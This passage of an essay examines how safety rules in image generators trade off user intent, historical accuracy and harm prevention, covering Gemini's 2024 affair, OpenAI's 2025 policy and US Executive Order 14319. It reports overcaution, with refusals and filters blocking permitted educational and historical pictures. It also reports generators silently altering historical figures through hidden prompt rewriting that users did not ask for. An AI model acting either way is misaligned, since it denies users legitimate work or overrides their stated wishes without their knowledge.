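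### War, slavery and medical scenes

None of these studies tested whether a generator could still draw war, slavery or surgery in ways that its provider's policy allowed. The strongest direct evidence of a related loss concerns nudity. At its medium setting, Safe Latent Diffusion tended to put nude figures in bikinis, and at stronger settings it added more clothing, such as a dress. The weak setting could leave nudes in oil paintings unchanged. A generator with strong steering would therefore probably clothe figures that should be nude in a Renaissance scene.

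The effect on permitted pictures of violence has to be inferred. Erasure does the most damage to closely related subjects, and a permitted battle scene is much closer to forbidden gore than a tiger is to a cat. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) introduces a measure of whether a model can still depict related subjects, such as "camera" after the erasure of "gun", but muskets and cannon are more closely related to guns than cameras are. The list in Safe Latent Diffusion includes weapons, blood, suffering, humiliation and brutality, which make up much of what an honest picture of a battlefield, a field hospital or a slave auction would show. OpenAI's data filters for DALL·E 2 removed many harmless pictures along with violent ones. OpenAI did not describe the harmless pictures, but they could have included war photographs and medical illustrations.

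Content rules can block pictures of a war. In *Generic visuality of war?* (2025), researchers prompted two generators for scenes from Russia's war against Ukraine. The Russian generator Kandinsky blocked 49% of the prompts, including some that used the Kremlin's term "liberation", and Midjourney blocked none. Because these results concern refusals, they do not show what either generator had learned to depict or could no longer depict.

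DALL·E 3's generator could draw indoor farms, but the prompt rewriter kept them out of the pictures. A gap in what the generator learned would be harder to correct than this mistake, because a better prompt cannot supply the missing details.

The usual safety tests would also miss such losses, or even reward them. Their detectors flag blood and injuries, so a bloodless picture of a field hospital passes whether or not the policy allowed blood. Cheng and colleagues excluded generators with fine-tuned or guided safety rules from their test of over-refusal. To measure these losses, researchers would need to give the same generator permitted historical prompts before and after the rules were built in, and ask historians or doctors which necessary details had disappeared.

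## Which aim should give way, and who decides?

When developers build a rule into a generator, they decide in advance which aim will give way, usually without telling the user. Google and OpenAI have stated some of their priorities publicly, and the US government has written its own into federal contracts. All three object to systems that change historical people without being asked. They agree much less about prompts that don't specify what the people should look like, and about who should judge what is accurate.

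### What Google and OpenAI promised

After the Gemini affair, Raghavan promised a range of people for open-ended prompts and accurate pictures for prompts that name a type of person or a historical setting. This promise assumes that users who mention the past want accuracy, so it does not settle what Gemini should do for a user who wants the Founding Fathers shown as women.

OpenAI settled that case in March 2025 by putting attributes the user states ahead of historical accuracy. If the user states none, the people in the image should match any historical group the prompt refers to, and the model should fill in the remaining details from context. OpenAI eventually wants images for open-ended prompts to reflect the user's location, so "a doctor" might produce different people in Lagos and Oslo.

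Content policy limits how far a model can follow user intent or depict history accurately. OpenAI's rules generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional settings but aimed to prevent graphic, photorealistic violence in some contexts. OpenAI admitted that it was hard to distinguish harmful violence from violence shown for education or documentation. It chose to be more permissive in such cases than it had been with DALL·E, and more careful with users who might be under 18.

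### The case for creative freedom

Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the looser rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), an essay published the week they took effect. Jang argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create, partly because they cannot foresee what people will use the tools for. Staff had caught themselves asking whether better memes were worth the risk that someone would use them to hurt people. Jang thought this was the wrong question because it requires people to justify small everyday pleasures against imagined worst cases. Jang added that refusals also prevent jokes, lessons and ideas, and that nobody can measure this loss.

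The essay describes two requests that OpenAI's model used to refuse: to make a person's eyes look "more Asian", and to make a person heavier. The refusals were meant to avoid offence, but they implied that these traits were offensive in themselves.

Jang makes a good point about uncounted losses, but some harms also go uncounted. For example, someone whose face appears in a humiliating fake may be turned down for a job because of it and never find out.

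OpenAI broke most clearly with the past when it decided to allow pictures of adult public figures, citing educational, historical, satirical and political uses. It still tried to block photorealistic pictures of underage public figures, and any picture that broke its rules on violence, hate, erotic content or illicit instructions, whoever it showed. Jang wrote that OpenAI preferred to let people opt out rather than decide who was "important enough" to protect.

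An opt-out list avoids that decision, but the people depicted have to know it exists and opt out themselves. Two weeks after the launch, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noted many pictures of public figures and suggested that politicians had either chosen not to opt out or did not know they could. The dead cannot opt out, so the list offers little protection to most people in historical pictures.

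OpenAI may have had other motives. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* points to competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and to political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke". This does not refute Jang's arguments, but rules that a company adopts under such pressure may change if the pressure changes.

These statements describe the products of 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI said from the start that it would revise its rules. The Brennan Center's 2026 tests of election pictures are a better guide to what the products allow now. In those tests, only OpenAI's safeguards had clearly improved by October.

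### Four ways to rank the aims

People who argue about these rules tend to start from one of four principles:

- The user decides.
- The picture should be accurate unless the user chooses otherwise.
- The provider answers for the overall pattern of who appears.
- The law and protection from harm come first.

Four requests show where the aims differ. The first is for the Founding Fathers played by an all-female cast. The second is from a teacher preparing a lesson on the Holocaust, who wants a picture of SS guards and newly arrived prisoners at Auschwitz in 1944. The third is "a CEO". The fourth is for a realistic news photograph of a serving senator's arrest, which never happened.

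| Request | The user decides | Accuracy by default | Overall pattern | Law and harm first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-female Founding Fathers | Draw it | Draw it, in period costume | Draw it | Draw it |
| Holocaust lesson | Draw what the teacher describes | Draw the people and insignia as they were | Show the full range of real victims across many pictures | Draw it if the purpose is educational |
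| "A CEO" | No answer until the user chooses | Any plausible person | Vary the people across pictures | No objection |
| False news photograph | Draw it | Draw it, because the user chose the falsehood | No answer | Refuse, or make the falsehood obvious |

All four principles allow the all-female cast. Gemini's pictures in 2024 were objectionable because users had not asked for them, and none of the principles requires a provider to refuse the same pictures to a user who asks for them.

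The main argument for letting users decide is that they know what a picture is for. A provider usually cannot tell whether a request is for a textbook or a comedy. Developers have tended to steer generators towards a mix of people fixed in advance, but *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* argues that users need to control the mix themselves.

But a user who types "a CEO" has not decided the person's sex or ethnicity, so the provider's default determines both. The tool can also influence what people ask for. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, warn that a system designed only to carry out intentions can entrench bad ones, because users never see another way to interpret the prompt. In the case of the false photograph, the senator bears most of the harm but had no say in the request.

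An accurate default protects people who could not spot a mistake, such as a pupil who has never seen a picture of the court of Mali. Creative users lose very little, since they can ask for something else in a few words. The weak point is the exception for users who choose to depart from the facts, because the user who orders the false news photograph knows that the arrest never happened, but the people who see it later do not. By contrast, an all-female signing of the Declaration of Independence is obviously not a record of the event. A better exception would depend on whether viewers are likely to recognise the departure, as well as on what the user asked for. OpenAI attaches data about a picture's origin to the file, but this helps only viewers who have the original file and check it.

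The provider has to take most of the responsibility for the overall pattern, because nobody else can see or change it. Any single picture of a male CEO is plausible, so a user who gets one has no reason to complain and no way to know whether a million other users got one too. The objection is that the provider then has to choose a target balance, and OpenAI itself denies that there is one correct balance. The provider could at least publish its target and vary only the details the prompt doesn't specify.

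A set of historical pictures can also mislead when each picture is accurate. If every generated picture of prisoners at Auschwitz showed men, each could be accurate, but a pupil who saw 50 of them would get a false idea of the victims, who included a great many women and children. The set as a whole should follow the historical record, not show every ethnic group in equal shares, which would make the pictures false.

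The strongest case for putting harm first is the false photograph. The senator never agreed to take part, and a correction may not reach everyone who saw the fake. But a provider that worries mainly about harm will also refuse teachers. In OpenAI's March 2025 tests on violent, abusive or hateful images, a category that would include pictures for a lesson about Auschwitz, the system fulfilled 91.7% of the allowed requests written by human testers. That share fell to 79.5% when OpenAI added refusals by the chat model. Jang argued that a complete ban on swastikas could erase meaningful conversations, and German criminal law, which bans the public display of Nazi symbols, makes exceptions for teaching and art.

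Preventing harm can also mean changing a picture's form without removing its subject. A realistic generated image of arrivals at Auschwitz could pass for one of the genuine photographs, or give Holocaust deniers an excuse to question them all. A picture that is clearly an illustration, with the correct uniforms and badges, would serve the lesson with much less risk.

Law is a less reliable guide than harm, because some governments use laws to hide facts. The Russian generator Kandinsky blocked almost half of one study's prompts about the war against Ukraine. If Russian law was the reason, the company behind Kandinsky put the law ahead of historical accuracy.

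The four principles conflict less than they seem to, because each is most convincing for a different kind of request. A system could first refuse pictures that would seriously harm other people, then follow what the user has specified, then match what the prompt refers to, and vary only the details that are still undecided. OpenAI's March 2025 rules come close to this order. Someone still has to decide what counts as serious harm and what a prompt refers to, and the US government has claimed part of that role for the systems it buys.

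### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. Its first example is "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, which the order blames on training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. The order does not name Gemini, but these examples match Gemini's output. The order also cites "another AI model" that refused to produce pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other groups, which resembles Fox Business's account of Gemini.

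The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

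On a plain reading, a hidden instruction to vary depictions of the Founding Fathers would breach both principles, while an all-female cast requested by the user would breach neither. An instruction to vary pictures of CEOs is harder to classify. Under the order, vendors can show openness about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, so a published instruction would be easier to defend than a secret one. But the order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI, so an agency might object even to a published instruction.

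The order opens with that example, but its binding part applies only to models that produce "natural-language responses", and only when a federal agency buys them, so it does not cover image generators. The order also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. Google could therefore sell the public a generator that draws Black Vikings without violating the order.

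In December 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies that buy image, voice or mixed-media tools should use it "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. Agencies must also ask about language models inside other products. A chat model that rewrites prompts for an image generator would probably count, so the stricter rules for language models could cover the part of Gemini that most likely caused the trouble in 2024, even though they would not cover the generator.

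For every language model, agencies have to request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a summary of the model, system or data, such as a system card;
- resources that help people use the model properly;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for system prompts, bias test results and the kinds of output that filters restrict. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor must pay for removing the model. The guidance exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The guidance will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

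Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) required a new clause in most of the department's AI contracts. It lets the department apply the principles to models other than language models, and calls for independent tests, such as giving a model paired prompts and comparing its answers. For now, it leaves out contracts for outside organisations to run the department's facilities, because the principles are hard to apply to research.

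The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, adopted a milder version. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of its contract clause after two rounds of public comment. The clause became mandatory on 19 October 2026. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and provide documents and test methods tied to the principles if the agency asks. The government can also test language models for "unsolicited ideological content".

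The order was still in force on 20 October, when the Pentagon issued contract templates to carry it out and reminded its buyers that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's branches can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase.

### Support and criticism

At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Supporters can make a better case by pointing out that Gemini altered historical figures without being asked, and that a government that relies on AI for facts has good reason to avoid products that do so. Any large customer can also set conditions for what it buys. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the guidance as fairly limited, because it bans no particular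 model and mainly requires vendors to explain how their models work.

Critics object most to the word "neutrality". The Electronic Privacy Information Center and its partners argued that the General Services Administration's draft did not define it, so the government could decide for itself which models complied and press developers to change them to suit an administration's politics. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the final clause still left some room for political abuse, but less than the drafts did.

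The law firm Baker Botts saw a tension in an early draft, which demanded truthful outputs but also named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of forbidden ideology. A model's accurate answer about the history of discrimination might not satisfy both demands if an official judged it ideological. Hickok (2026) criticises the budget office's guidance as too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides little scrutiny of existing contracts.

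The critics are right that the neutrality principle is vague, and the problem is especially clear in pictures. The truth-seeking principle gives a definite answer for how to draw the Founding Fathers, but neither principle gives one for "a CEO". OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew almost only white people for prompts such as "a person", and it is hard to see why that is more neutral than a varied set. The order treats deliberate correction as a possible source of bias but does not mention the skew that a generator learns from its data. A provider that removed every correction to satisfy the order would still show a particular kind of person by default.

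### Who can say what is accurate?

A rule that puts historical accuracy first also needs someone to say what happened. This is easy for the Founding Fathers, because their names and portraits survive, but the record is incomplete for other subjects. Cleopatra's father belonged to a dynasty of Macedonian Greek origin, but historians do not know for certain who her mother was. Unlike a written account, an image has to give Cleopatra a definite face and skin tone, so the uncertainty has to be explained in a caption or shown by offering several versions.

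In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić use a language model to estimate who took part in everyday activities in past centuries. They write that the estimates cannot replace historical records or experts, and that they do not want to prescribe a "correct" way to show the past. They treat plausibility as one measure alongside others, such as cultural sensitivity and how well the picture matches the prompt. That is sensible for a prompt as broad as "a person cooking in the 18th century", but it would be too cautious for a picture of the signers of the Declaration of Independence, because we know who they were.

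Shaw and colleagues go further, arguing that competing accounts and unequal power shape the historical record itself, so appealing to accuracy does not settle the question. They also doubt that there is always a clear line between prompts that should show a range of people and prompts that should not. They cite the musical *Hamilton*, in which actors of colour play the Founding Fathers to great acclaim. But people who buy a ticket to *Hamilton* know that they are watching a particular production, whereas Gemini's users asked for the founders and received a reinterpretation they had not chosen. The example therefore supports letting people choose such pictures much more than it supports imposing them.

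Their experiment gives some evidence on when people welcome variety. Twenty-nine participants, recruited through university departments and student groups, each chose a subject involving people, such as the Chinese Communist Revolution or a gun owner. Each made a collage of ten pictures with a plain image-generation interface, then tried to improve it with three other interfaces in varying order. All four interfaces used the same model, FLUX.1 Schnell.

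One interface imitated Gemini by rewriting every prompt to state each person's ancestry and gender, using an instruction reportedly leaked from DALL·E. Another suggested more detailed or attractive versions of the prompt. The third, which the researchers call "agonistic" after a theory of democracy that values open disagreement, searched Wikipedia for controversies about the subject. It then offered several interpretations, each with a source and an explanation of why it might differ from what the user expected. The user chose one before the system drew the final pictures.

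Participants replaced an average of 1.7 pictures when using the Gemini-style interface and 3.1 when using the agonistic one. They gave diversity as a reason for 28% of the pictures they added with the Gemini-style interface and 48% of those they added with the agonistic one. Imposing diversity was therefore less effective at persuading people to include it. Participants also felt less in control with the Gemini-style interface than with the plain generator. One said its pictures of the Chinese Revolution looked as if "modern people were slapped into the wrong time period".

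Another participant resisted racially varied pictures of the signing of the Declaration of Independence, then changed their mind when the agonistic interface's explanation drew on Haiti's declaration. The participant realised that many countries have a declaration of independence, and called their first approach "narrow-minded". In this case variety did not reduce accuracy, because the prompt could refer to a different event with different people.

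*Synthetic History* cites the experiment as a sign that people accept diversity more readily when a system presents it openly and in an authentic context. The results support that, but they do not show how much of the effect came from the explanations, because the agonistic interface also let people choose and the Gemini-style one did not. The interface that only suggested better prompts also offered a choice, without the sourced explanations, and scored about as well for control and appropriateness. Participants cited diversity 12 percentage points more often with it than with the plain generator, compared with 19 points more often with the agonistic interface. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a choice. The study was also small, and participants had up to 45 minutes to think about a collage, far longer than most people spend on a picture.

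Participants also did not always judge pictures by the facts. When considering pictures for a collage about Arabs, one participant first said that a picture of a Sudanese Arab would fill a gap, then rejected it because it felt unfamiliar. Some wanted pictures that went beyond what they believed was realistic. User approval is useful evidence about whether a system respects people's wishes, but it cannot establish what the past looked like.

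Wikipedia has an advantage over a provider's hidden rule because anyone can read it and challenge it. But the agonistic interface ranked articles by how intensely people had edited them, and people can fight over an article without good reason. In a lesson on the Holocaust, the same method could present denial as one more interpretation. A system that offers competing views still has to rely on historians to exclude those that the evidence has refuted.
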